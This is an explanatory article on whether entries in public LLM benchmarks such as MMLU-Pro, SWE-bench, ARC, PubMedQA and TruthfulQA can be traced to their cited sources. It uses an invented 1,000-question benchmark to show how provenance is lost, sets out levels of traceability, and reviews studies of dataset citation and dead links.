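# Dataset provenance and traceability in public LLM benchmarks: can released entries be matched to their cited sources?

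## How a question gets from its source into a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature on the weaknesses of benchmarks.

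An entry is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its reference answer. Entries are also called items, samples or examples. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a test item as an individual question or problem and notes that people use the word "benchmark" in different ways. The answer key is the full set of reference answers. The release is the set of files that the benchmark's makers publish, usually on a data-sharing site. It is distinct from the paper that describes the files, and the two can disagree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore treats the documented behaviour and the behaviour of the public files as separate layers of evidence.

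A model that gets 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 entries right scores 70%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. A common estimate of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of entries. Here that gives √(0.7 × 0.3)/√1,000, or about 1.4 percentage points, and so a 95% range of roughly 67% to 73%. This calculation assumes that the 1,000 entries represent some wider population, and it is difficult to say which population without knowing where the entries came from.

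### Four origins of an entry

Benchmark makers can write entries themselves, take them from exams or websites, reuse them from an earlier dataset, or generate them with a model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found handcrafted entries in 43.3% of the benchmarks, material from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, human exams and other pre-existing sources in 38.2%, and LLM-generated data in 31.2%. These shares overlap because only 33.6% of the benchmarks relied on a single type of source.

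Generated material has probably become more common since. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to label 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduce or update a test resource for LLMs. The share of papers with model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and then stayed near one half. Wang did not measure the accuracy of these labels, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. About 95% of the 2026 papers still use a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting states, so it still makes sense to ask where a given entry came from.

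What an entry can be matched to depends on its origin. An entry that the benchmark's makers wrote themselves was not copied from an earlier text, although it may be based on one. *AusClinBench* (2026), a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical policy, documents its sources carefully. Each entry includes the address of the official source, the date of access and a word-for-word quote that supports the answer, and a program fetches the source again to confirm that the quote is still there. If a question came from an exam or website, a text that resembles it exists elsewhere, or did when the question was copied. An entry taken from an earlier dataset also exists in that dataset, but the dataset got it from somewhere else, so the original source still has to be found.

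Generated entries can be the hardest to trace by their wording. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) contains 505 questions based on two textbooks and a set of open course materials. The procedure for generating them uses concepts from these works but avoids copying or closely paraphrasing their sentences, partly for copyright reasons. Searching the textbooks for a question's wording should therefore find nothing, even when the stated source is correct. Each question can instead be traced through its metadata, which gives the source, chapter, licence and retrieval date.

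A single benchmark can also mix these origins. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, combines synthetic questions, university exam questions and questions that volunteers submitted through a web portal. No single tracing method will suit every entry in such a benchmark.

### An invented benchmark

A benchmark's makers may know where every entry came from while outsiders have no way to find out. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and report that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom benchmark datasets were created. They link this partly to the low status of dataset work in machine learning, where building models earns more credit, and partly to the habit of reusing datasets, which complicates documentation. They cite two earlier studies for the finding and do not estimate how often tracing fails, so their survey is good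 evidence that specialists know the problem well but little evidence of how many benchmarks have it.

Consider an invented benchmark of 1,000 entries, whose makers describe its origins in their paper as follows.

| Stated source | Entries | What the paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| A public repository of 5,000 questions | 300 | The repository's address |
| An earlier dataset | 500 | The dataset's name |
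| A website | 200 | The address of the homepage |

The release is one file with two columns, questions and answers. Row 412 could be one of the 300, one of the 500 or one of the 200. The totals in the paper may be correct, but they don't identify the source of any single row, so a reader who wants to check row 412 has only its wording to go on. Traceability, meaning how far an outsider can follow an entry back to its source, is therefore low for this benchmark.

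### From source to score

Suppose row 412 began as a physics exercise on the website. Students had to calculate how much heat a 2 kg copper block gives off when it cools from 80 °C to 20 °C, looking up copper's specific heat in a table higher on the page. A worked solution followed. A team member found the exercise and pasted it into a spreadsheet.

The address of the exact page and the date of copying are easy to lose at this point. The date matters because the page may change later, and it also helps determine whether the exercise could have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a published benchmark can describe its sources. It takes its 12,032 questions from four places: MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects; two science datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench; and a website with science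 and engineering problems. For the website, the paper cites a page that lists subjects. In slides about the benchmark, Wenhu Chen, one of the team, describes these problems as hand-picked from the internet.

The next step is selection. The invented team kept the copper exercise and passed over others on the same site because they seemed too easy or needed a diagram. Without a record of the rule and the rejected questions, nobody can tell whether the 200 that remain are typical of the site. Wang and colleagues stated their rule for the MMLU part of their benchmark. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions. Someone with the same models and settings could try to repeat that step, but hand-picking leaves no procedure to repeat. Selection history can also be available when other information is missing.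 Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, cut a set of 3,000 questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, to 2,492, and kept the original set and a list of the deletions.

The exercise then needs editing because it was copied without its table of specific heats. An editor adds the value for copper, 385 joules per kilogram per kelvin, to the question and cuts the reference to the table. This edit is sensible, but the entry's wording no longer matches the page. If the team keeps neither the original wording nor a note of the edit, a later search for the exact sentence will fail, and the reader will not know whether the exercise was edited or was never on the site.

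The entry also needs a reference answer, which a person or, increasingly, a model extracts from the worked solution. Here the solution multiplies 2 by 385 by 60 to get 46,200 joules, or 46.2 kilojoules. If the extracted answer is "46.2 joules", a reader who notices the mistake cannot tell from the release whether the error came from the website or the extraction.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to extract short answers from the website's solutions, checked the results against the solutions by hand, and then sent the questions to expert reviewers. The reviewers still found 483 incorrect answers among the website questions and 11 among those from SciBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the website errors to flawed or incomplete extraction, and a further 350 incorrect answers to mistakes already present in MMLU. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote additional options intended to be wrong, to bring most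 questions up to ten choices, and the experts had to remove some that were correct. A question in the finished benchmark may therefore combine a problem written by a person with an answer extracted by a model and wrong options written by a model. The makers could see where the errors clustered because they knew each question's source, which a reader of a two-column release would not know.

When the team merges the copper exercise with the other 999 entries and shuffles the file, the label "website" is lost unless it has its own column. Subject labels can sometimes narrow the search. According to the breakdown in Chen's slides, all 1,101 law questions in MMLU-Pro come from the original MMLU, while 902 of the 969 engineering questions are new additions. The subject label is therefore enough to identify the immediate source of a law question, but it leaves several possibilities for an engineering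 question. The mix of sources also affects results, as the paper attributes the low engineering scores largely to the new website questions, which need long derivations.

Merging also carries over any errors in the earlier dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an older case. The German Credit dataset, a sample of bank customers from 1994, circulated for years with a faulty guide to its codes. Under housing, the guide gave code 2 as "own" when it meant "rent", and the mistake could not be settled from the data alone. Groemping tracked down the papers that describe the data's origins, worked out the correct codes and contributed a corrected version in 2019.

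Source information that a team has kept can also be lost when the dataset is uploaded. Li and Huang had a model generate their questions from classical and instructional texts. They report that 975 of the 1,038 case questions in the final set derive from just four works, so they evidently had the link from question to source. The public files omit the field that gives each question's source, so an outsider cannot redo the count. Longjohn and colleagues note that machine-learning datasets often lack a persistent identifier, a permanent reference like those for journal articles, and may exist only on GitHub or a personal website. Copies of a dataset then come to differ. Several versions of the Iris dataset, a classic set of flower measurements, circulated for years with different values for the same flowers, so published results on "Iris" are not necessarily comparable.

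Most people who run a benchmark never open the original files. They use a harness, the code that puts the questions to a model and grades the replies. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Some harnesses come with many public benchmarks already installed. Users can lose track of which version they are running and what was changed when it was copied, and some questions may be left out. OpenAI, for example, ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

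The damage from copying varies. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores match independent runs, even though nearly every harness uses differently worded instructions. Benchmarks in which a model acts inside a simulated environment have more parts that can break. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and tested the copies against the originals. A later human review included four tasks from one of them, GAIA2. On all four, the converted version never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time regardless of what the model did.

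Scoring is the last step. The harness extracts an answer from the model's reply and compares it with the key. In MMLU-Pro, the code searches the reply for a phrase such as "answer is" followed by a letter, then tries a second pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail, so a few points in a total can come from luck. On row 412 of the invented benchmark, a model that correctly answers 46.2 kilojoules gets no credit because the key gives the unit as joules. The published result is one figure, say 70%. A reader who distrusts the 200 website entries would need the model's result on every entry, and a label showing which entries came from the website, to recompute the score without them.

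## Provenance, traceability and the notions they are confused with

Benchmark makers can document an entry's origin in more or less detail, and people use the same few words, mainly "provenance" and "traceability", for very different levels of detail. In the invented benchmark, for example, a column that listed "website" for row 412 would help a reader, but not enough to find the copper exercise.

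### Provenance, traceability, atomic source and lineage

Provenance is an entry's history, meaning where it came from and who changed it, when and how. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance slightly differently, as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data. Separating the history from the record is useful for benchmarks because every entry has a history, even if nobody recorded it.

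Traceability is the degree to which an outsider can follow a released entry back to its source and confirm that the two match. If the team that copied the copper exercise never publishes the page's address, the team knows the entry's provenance but outsiders cannot trace it. Outsiders can also trace an entry to some extent without a record from its makers. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) encouraged the annotators who rechecked MMLU questions to search the web for each question's exact wording. A successful search gave the annotators a potential source, even though Gema and colleagues describe MMLU's own annotation procedure as under-documented.

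A source found later is weaker evidence of a benchmark entry's origin than one the makers recorded at the time. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the origins of LLM training data, make a similar distinction for the sources that accompany a model's answers. A system can keep the link to a document while it writes the answer, or it can look for a supporting document afterwards, which in their view only simulates tracing. Similarly, the page an annotator finds for a benchmark question may be a copy that the makers never saw.

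An entry's atomic source is the point where somebody first wrote or collected it, before any datasets copied it. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a study of training data for a method that rewards a model when a program finds its answer correct. Its examples of atomic sources are a book, a website, a competition and a crowdsourcing effort. The paper attributes more than 99.7% of 1.45 million training examples to 20 atomic sources, an average of about 72,000 examples per source. Someone who knows an entry's atomic source may therefore still have a whole website to search.

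Lineage is the chain of datasets through which an entry passed between its atomic source and the release. Huang and colleagues describe how multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath-CoT were rewritten as open-ended ones for Eurus-2-RL-Data and then reused in many later datasets. The lineage of such a question in a later dataset includes both NuminaMath-CoT and Eurus-2-RL-Data. Hohensinner and colleagues use "lineage" more broadly, for every transformation of data over its lifetime, and note that people often mistake it for a synonym of provenance. The narrower meaning suits benchmarks because a question's passage from dataset to dataset needs its own term.

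A reader can know part of a question's lineage without knowing its atomic source. For example, a law question in MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU, but that does not reveal where it came from before MMLU. Conversely, a question labelled with the name and year of a school exam has a clear atomic source, even if nobody knows how many datasets it passed through.

### Availability, reproducibility, correctness and licensing

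A benchmark is available if people can download its files. The invented benchmark is available but almost untraceable. Huang and colleagues call datasets of this kind "openly-closed" because the data are public but their provenance is opaque. They connect this with "provenance collapse", the loss of information about where data came from, who modified them and whether anyone can trust them. The term "openly-closed" comes from work on training data but fits benchmarks equally well.

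The term "closed" covers both deliberate omissions and accidents such as a lost spreadsheet, because the effect is the same. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets, give two reasons why people fail to acknowledge where data came from: the work involved at large scale, and growing scrutiny over copyright. Of these, only the scrutiny over copyright is a reason to hide a source.

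Traceability without availability is less common. A team could publish only the exam names and question numbers for its benchmark and leave users to find the exam papers. A partial example is the multimodal version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models resolve reported problems in real software. According to the SWE-bench dataset guide, the makers of this version, which includes screenshots, leave the reference solution, the tests and the image links empty in the test set. The guide does not list the address of the original code change among the empty fields. If the test set includes that address, a reader can trace the entry and probably find the missing solution too.

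A benchmark score is reproducible if another team can run the same test and get the same result. With the same file, harness, model and settings, anyone should get about 70% again on the invented benchmark, including the mark lost to the wrong unit in row 412, without knowing where that row came from. SWE-bench Verified is easier to trace but harder to reproduce. Its entries have fields for the original code changes, but OpenAI did not manage to run the full set.

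Correctness means that the answer key is right, which traceability does not guarantee. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, part of the international vocabulary of measurement, defines the traceability of a measurement as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference. A note adds that such a chain does not rule out mistakes. A benchmark entry can likewise come from a known page and have a wrong answer. Gema and colleagues found chemistry questions in MMLU whose reference answers differed from those in the source.

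An untraceable entry can also be correct. Anyone who knows the specific heat of copper can work out that the block gives off 46.2 kilojoules, whoever wrote the exercise. But a reader cannot calculate what share of people gave a certain reply in a survey, and needs to know which survey the writer meant.

Licensing concerns what people may legally do with the data. Mahari and colleagues treat licences as part of data provenance, which suits readers who need to know whether they may train a model on a dataset. But a licence is little help to a reviewer who wants to check a question. MMLU's licence, which Gema and colleagues report as MIT, allows almost any use but does not identify the source of any individual question.

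Users of ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions, can learn where a question came from and still be unsure whether they may pass it on. One version of the files has fields for the exam, the year and the original question number. On the dataset's page, AI2 (2018), the institute that made ARC, lists a CC BY-SA licence, which permits sharing and commercial use, but also asks that nobody else distribute the data and that people use it only for non-commercial research.

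Licence labels are also unreliable. Mahari and colleagues found no stated licence for more than 70% of popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's authors had chosen. Their audit covers training data and leaves out MMLU, so these percentages may not hold for benchmarks. They also point out that dataset makers often assume they own everything in a dataset, but ownership depends on where the material came from. Traceability can therefore help settle a licence, because a reader who knows the source can look up its terms. The Hugging Face page for *SWE rebench V2*, a large collection of software tasks, shows a licence field for each entry beside its repository.

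### Six levels of traceability

Traceability is a matter of degree. The table sets out six levels and what each would require for the copper exercise.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Row 412 at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Source named | Say which book, site, repository or dataset the entry came from | The website's name beside the row |
| Source located | Get to that source | The address of the homepage |
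| Snapshot fixed | Consult the version that the makers used | An archived copy of the site from the day of copying |
| Entry identified within the source | Point to the item that became the entry | The address of the page and the exercise number |
| Text confirmed to match | Compare the item with the entry and account for any differences | The exercise and the row side by side |
| Changes reproducible | Turn the item into the entry by following recorded steps | A note to add copper's specific heat, cut the reference to the table and take the answer from the solution |

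A snapshot is a version of a source that cannot change unnoticed. In a code repository, a commit identifies one saved state of the files. A checksum identifies the contents of a single file. It is a short code calculated from those contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. For a web page, a date is useful only if somebody archived the page at about that time. W3C treats the BBC's news homepage on 3 April 2012 and a day later as two different things, because an item had disappeared in between. In measurement, JCGM similarly requires a description of the reference to include the time it was used.

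The levels usually build on one another, but an entry can miss one and still reach the next. For example, an exam's name, year and question number identify a question exactly, and the year may be enough to determine the version, even if the reader does not know where to get the exam paper. Reporting which levels an entry reaches is therefore more informative than giving it a single grade.

Names also vary in precision. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) met this problem in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, when they traced the models and datasets behind several LLMs. A paper might mention "Olmo 3 32B" while the accompanying code pointed to a particular version of that model. They attached each claim to the most specific version that the evidence supported and left the rest open. The same rule works for benchmark entries. If the evidence shows only that a question came from some version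 of MMLU, a reviewer should record that and not guess which version.

Unlike the earlier levels, confirming the text requires somebody to open the source and compare it with the entry. Makers can fill in a name, an address, a commit and a question number without anyone checking them, and a wrong address can look as convincing as a right one. The program that rechecks the quotes in *AusClinBench* automates part of the comparison with the source.

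The invented benchmark does poorly on this scale. For the 300 repository questions as a group, the paper locates the source but gives no commit, so it fixes no snapshot. It names but does not locate the earlier dataset behind the 500, and it locates the website behind the other 200 through the homepage, without a date. Row 412 has no source label, so it does not even reach the level of a named source. A source column would raise each row to its group's level. To identify the entries, the makers would also need to supply a question number for each of the 300, a row identifier and dataset version for the 500, and a page address and exercise number for the 200.

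### The fields in five benchmarks

Published field lists give a first indication of how traceable real benchmarks are, although a listed field can still be blank in some rows. The lists compared here come from SWE-bench's guide, AI2's page on ARC and TensorFlow's catalogue page *pubmed qa*, which describes PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the source is a sample record on Hugging Face. The evidence on MMLU is indirect and comes from Gema and colleagues.

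| Benchmark | Fields about origin | What they lead to | Furthest level the fields support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Repository, issue address, pull request address, base commit, date | A problem report and the code change that resolved it | Entry identified; snapshot fixed for the code |
| PubMedQA, 1,000 labelled questions | An identifier called "pubid" | A research article | Entry identified |
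| ARC, CSV version | Exam name, year, grade, original question number | A question in a school exam | Entry identified, but without an address for the exam |
| ARC, JSON version | One identifier, such as MCAS_2000_4_6 | Apparently an exam, a year and a grade | Source named |
| TruthfulQA | A source address | A page that supports the answer | None for the question |
| MMLU | None among the three columns that Gema and colleagues reused | Nothing | None |

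SWE-bench has the most detailed fields of the five. Each entry starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a pull request (the change a programmer proposed in response). The base commit identifies the exact version of the code, but people can edit the issue on GitHub after the benchmark's makers have copied it. A reader who finds a difference between the copy and the current issue would have to check the issue's edit history.

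In PubMedQA, "pubid" is evidently the article's number in PubMed, a database of medical research. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues explain in *PubMedQA* that each question is the title of an article or derives from one. The accompanying text is the article's abstract without its conclusion, and the conclusion serves as the long answer. A reader can therefore use the number to find the abstract and check most of an entry against it. The exception is the short answer of yes, no or maybe, which is not in the article and was added by experts for these 1,000 questions.

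The two versions of ARC show how a change of format can reduce traceability. AI2's CSV files have separate columns for the exam and the original question number. The JSON files have only an identifier, which AI2 describes as its own numbering, so the 6 in MCAS_2000_4_6 may not be the question's number on the exam. A copy of ARC in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also has an identifier but no fields for the exam name, year or original number. If the identifiers are unchanged, a user of that copy who knows about AI2's CSV files can look up the question there and recover the missing details.

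MMLU probably has no source field. Gema and colleagues took the question, the choices and the answer from the copy on Hugging Face and added a "source" column that their annotators filled in, which they would have had little reason to do if the copy already had one. This evidence is good but indirect, and opening the original files could settle the matter.

### Hard cases

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) state in *TruthfulQA* that they wrote all 817 questions themselves and that the web address under "source" in the dataset's records supports the answers. In the sample record, the question is what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds, and the source is a page about whether a watermelon will grow in your belly. A search of that page for the question's wording could fail even though the documentation is accurate.

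W3C's account of derivation helps explain why. If an artist mixes paint but never applies it, the finished painting does not derive from that paint, although both belong to the same activity. Something counts as a source only if it influences the result. The watermelon page may have influenced the reference answer, but nothing in the record suggests that the question came from it.

When a benchmark's makers write a question themselves, they are its atomic source, and its provenance consists of who wrote it, when and by what procedure. Lin and colleagues wrote the TruthfulQA questions in two batches. They tested the first on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without this test. To judge whether the benchmark is unusually hard for GPT-3, a reader needs to know which batch each question belongs to, and a web address cannot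 provide that information.

A paraphrase is based on an earlier text. W3C distinguishes a quotation, which copies all or part of something, from a revision, which keeps substantial content from an original. The edited copper exercise is a revision, and a careful reader could still confirm the match. Suppose a team member read the exercise, closed the page and wrote a new one about an aluminium pan. W3C deliberately does not specify when one thing derives from another, and no rule about shared words would settle this case. The website is a source of the aluminium question if the writer worked from it, but an outsider could confirm this only from a record, because the question would look like any other exercise on specific heat.

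Smaller changes produce near-duplicates, texts that differ only in wording, format or minor edits. These are easier to match, although a person may still have to decide. Huang and colleagues' tracing method, ATLAS, first looks for exact matches, then uses a similarity measure to propose others, which people judge case by case.

The atomic source of a model-generated entry is the run that produced it, meaning the model, its instructions, the material it received and the date. If the model worked from a textbook chapter, that chapter is also a source. *Med-CRAFT* (2025), for example, is a system that generates medical questions from videos. It stores the model version, settings and inputs for every step, and links each question to a segment of the original video. The segments are also linked to the questions, so an editor who finds a mistake in a segment can list all the questions that depend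 on it.

Even so, running the model again may produce a different question. To make the changes reproducible, the makers need to keep the settings, the model's original output and a record of any later edits. Even then, nobody can trace a sentence back through a model to everything that shaped it. Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered 1,060 dependencies behind four LLM releases, but they could recover only those that developers had declared, and they think the true number is likely higher.

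Deleting a source does not change an entry's provenance. W3C's example is Picasso's *The Painter*, which was lost in a plane accident but is still a Picasso. Traceability, however, can decline years after a release even if the files stay the same. If the physics website closes, an archived copy from before the benchmark's publication would restore most of what a reader needs. Without one, the address the makers recorded is still useful, but outsiders can no longer confirm it.

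*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series data, offers a sensible way to handle such gaps. The auditors recovered dead links through the Internet Archive where they could. They marked questions they could not answer as "unknown" or "undocumented", said what was missing, and labelled each value in the audit with the kind of evidence behind it. They also treated a fluent account of a dataset's origin as a defect if nothing supported it. This standard is useful for benchmarks, where a plausible guess about a missing source can easily be mistaken for a finding.

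The copper exercise might also appear in a textbook, on two homework sites and in a set of flashcards. The immediate source is the copy that the makers used, and the atomic source is wherever the exercise first appeared. Finding all the copies does not reveal which one the makers used, especially if the wording is identical. Someone checking whether an answer was extracted correctly needs the makers' copy, while someone settling a question of copyright needs to identify the original author. For contamination, every public copy matters because a model could have learned the exercise from any of them.

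## Why citing a repository or homepage does not identify the entries

The paper on the invented benchmark attributes 300 of its questions to a public repository of 5,000. Even if this is true and the link works, a reader who opens the repository cannot tell which 300 questions the team copied, whether the repository's questions have changed since then, or what the team changed after copying them. These problems have separate causes, and any one of them can keep a reader from matching an entry to its source.

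### From the citation to the entry

A cited repository or homepage usually holds more entries than the benchmark used. If a benchmark takes 300 questions from a repository of 5,000, the number of possible selections has 492 digits, and the same citation fits all of them. Two teams that each drew 300 questions at random would share 18 on average (6% of 300), and usually between 10 and 26, since the standard deviation is about 4. Both could truthfully cite the repository, although about 94% of each team's questions would be missing from the other's set.

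Random draws give similar scores on average. A model that can answer 3,500 of the 5,000 questions should get about 70% on either test, usually within 5 points. Without random draws, a team could take all 300 questions from the 3,500 that the model gets right, or all 300 from the 1,500 that it gets wrong, so the citation is compatible with any score from 0% to 100%. Such extreme selection is unlikely, but filtering by difficulty is a normal part of making a benchmark, as with the MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro.

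A link to a homepage gives the reader even less information for finding the data. In *Measuring data rot*, Briney (2024) examined links to research data in publications from the California Institute of Technology. Of 1,342 ordinary web addresses, 180 (13.4%) led to a website's homepage instead of a specific record. In *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE*, Federer (2022) checked by hand a random sample of 350 such addresses that still worked and could not find the data for 61 of them. In 43 of these cases, the paper and its data statement gave too little information to find the data on the site. For example, one statement named a university's research repository but not the dataset, and a search for the author's name did not find it.

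Citing a homepage can be enough if the citation also includes a precise identifier. Many of the papers in Federer's study gave the homepage of the Gene Expression Omnibus, a genetics database, together with an accession number, the database's own identifier for a dataset. A reader can find the right record by searching for that number. A benchmark would need to give a similar identifier for each question.

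The cited repository or homepage may also have changed since the team used it. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) examined about a million web addresses from scientific papers published between 1997 and 2012. For each address, the researchers looked for an archived copy from before the paper's publication and one from after it. If the two were nearly the same, they assumed that the paper's author had seen that version. They found such copies for about 30% of the addresses, and the text of over 75% of these pages had since changed. The homepage of IceCube, a neutrino observatory, changed dramatically in about three months of 2009, while a page at the University of Hawaii was identical after 19 years. The comparison covers the text of the whole page, so some of the altered pages may still contain the passage that mattered. A dead link at least produces an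 error message, but a reader cannot tell from the live page alone that its text has changed.

Repositories have the same problem. According to *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024), a GitHub link stops working only if the owner deletes or hides the repository, not when its contents are updated. If the invented repository grows to 5,200 questions and its maintainers correct 40 answers, the address stays the same. Because the benchmark's paper gives a figure of 5,000, a reader can search the repository's history for a version of that size. This may narrow down the snapshot, but it won't show which 300 questions the team took from it.

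To identify the entries taken from a cited repository or homepage, a reader also needs the selection rule. Even "we chose 300 at random" would not be enough, because repeating the draw requires the same software, the same list in the same order, and the seed used to start the random number generator. Other rules depend on conditions that nobody can restore. The image dataset Incidents1M, for example, consists of labels and web addresses, and users have to download the images themselves. *Theia* (2026), which adds captions to these images, required exactly 100,000 intact files and replaced each permanently failed download with one from the remaining 1.7 million addresses. Anyone who runs the same program a year later will encounter different dead links and end up with a different set of images. A list of the addresses that worked would be more useful here than the rule.

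Editing also makes entries harder to match, since a reader may look at the original question and not recognise it. The copper exercise, for example, lost its reference to a table and gained a number. Such changes can be routine in a field. *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025), a survey of programs that suggest scientific papers to read, covers a group of works that use two collections of computational linguistics papers. All of these works altered the collection before using it, often by removing part of it.

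The repository may have copied its entries from other sources. Its 5,000 questions could come from three textbooks and an older dataset, for example, and the citation would identify only the repository. Tracing the data further back sometimes fails. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of data about how students learn, gives the example of a paper that reused a dataset and cited the earlier paper it came from, but the earlier paper only described the data and offered no way to get them.

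Three teams could each cite the repository as the source of 300 questions. The first copies them faithfully, the second garbles 30 of the answers while copying, and the third has a model write 300 similar questions instead. All three could publish the same sentence and a file with the same two columns, so an outsider could not tell from the citation which team did what. The third case is probably rare, and this example is no reason to suspect benchmark makers of it. But unless somebody compares the texts, a reader who believes the questions are faithful copies is trusting the makers.

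A citation does identify the entries if it names a fixed version of a dataset and the team uses every question in that version without editing any. In the invented benchmark, this would be true of the 500 questions from the earlier dataset if that dataset had exactly 500 questions, the team had left them unchanged and the paper had named the version.

### How researchers cite data in other fields

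Several studies have examined how researchers refer to the data they use, although none of those described here concerns LLM evaluation. The largest, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026), surveys work on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or music to users. It examined 517 papers from 2001 to 2024, noted whether each gave a citation or a link for every dataset it used, and traced the datasets to their original sources by hand. Of the 270 datasets, 78% had a reference publication, but this figure does not measure how often the papers that used them cited that publication. In many cases the papers gave only the dataset's name, and some cited a secondary publication instead of the original.

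The papers did not always state a dataset's version either. MovieLens, a family of film-rating datasets, has several releases, and Mancino and colleagues could sometimes infer which one a paper used from the number of users or items it reported. When they could not, they recorded only "MovieLens", and this label still appeared often enough to be among the 30 most used datasets. Some papers also kept a dataset's original name after processing it in their own way. About three quarters of the papers appeared in highly ranked journals and conferences, so practice in the field as a whole may be worse.

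For *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), Heller, Rickman and colleagues selected 100 papers on machine learning for images from each year of a leading medical image computing conference between 2014 and 2018. Of the 218 papers that used an existing public dataset, 47 (21.6%) referred to one without a formal citation, such as by a footnote or name alone. In 11 instances the dataset had no indexed publication or record to cite. These numbers measure credit better than traceability, because a footnote with a web address can be easier to follow than a formal citation of an article.

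The third study, *A quest through interconnected datasets* (Liem, Taşcılar and Demetriou, 2024), covered far fewer papers in more depth. It started from the five most cited papers of 2021 and 2022 at ICASSP, a conference on speech and signal processing. The researchers had planned to systematically review how people labelled the data, but the papers contained so little information that the project became a search for the data's origins. They followed references, websites and README files back from each dataset until they reached an original one or got stuck. For ImageNet, a large image collection, they could trace some of the material to Flickr and search engines but no further.

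Liem and colleagues also found that datasets with different names can share a source. One of the five papers they examined reports results for a speech toolkit on more than two dozen datasets. Three of these, Aurora-4, the 4th CHiME and WSJ0-2/3mix, derive from WSJ0, a set of *Wall Street Journal* readings published in 1991. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the separate names suggest. Because the study covered only five papers and mostly training data, and one person did most of the tracing, it illustrates how tracing can fail but is not evidence of how often it does.

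All three studies concern whole datasets. Readers have little chance of finding a particular entry until they know which dataset a paper used, and then they still have to pick out 300 questions from 5,000. The studies' percentages should not be applied to LLM benchmark papers, which need their own count. Unclear references to datasets do seem to be common in machine learning, though. Longjohn and colleagues note that papers often refer to datasets by a mixture of names, descriptions and associated articles, which can be hard to untangle.

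### Dead links

A citation that once led to the right place may also stop working. Studies by Briney, by Federer, and by Mancino and colleagues tested links, as did *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) gives figures for links to data and methods in computer science, physics and mathematics, among other fields.

| Study | Links tested | Share that failed |
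|---|---|---|
| Briney | 2,166 data links from one university, mostly in papers from 2020 to 2022 | 5.4% |
| *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* | Code and data from papers of 2017 to 2022 | 9.4% overall; 29.8% for 2017 and 4.8% for 2022 |
| Mancino and colleagues | 186 links to recommender datasets | 12.4% |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Data and methods links in papers | About 15% for 2011; under 5% for 2021 |
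| Federer | 5,961 web addresses in papers five to seven years old | 24.9% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the links. Briney's overall figure is low partly because most of her links were recent, and for papers from 2016 to 2018 she found losses of 9.8% to 20.8%. Those losses, Federer's result and the software engineering figure for 2017 suggest that between 10% and 30% of such links fail within five to seven years. *The Rise of Open Science* reports a more encouraging loss of only about 15% for links from 2011.

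How often links fail also depends on where the data are kept. In software engineering, 32.6% of links to temporary file-sharing drives had failed, compared with 11.8% of links to personal homepages. Briney found that 5 of 152 GitHub links no longer worked. She also found losses of 1.7% for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals and data archives assign, and 5.9% for ordinary addresses.

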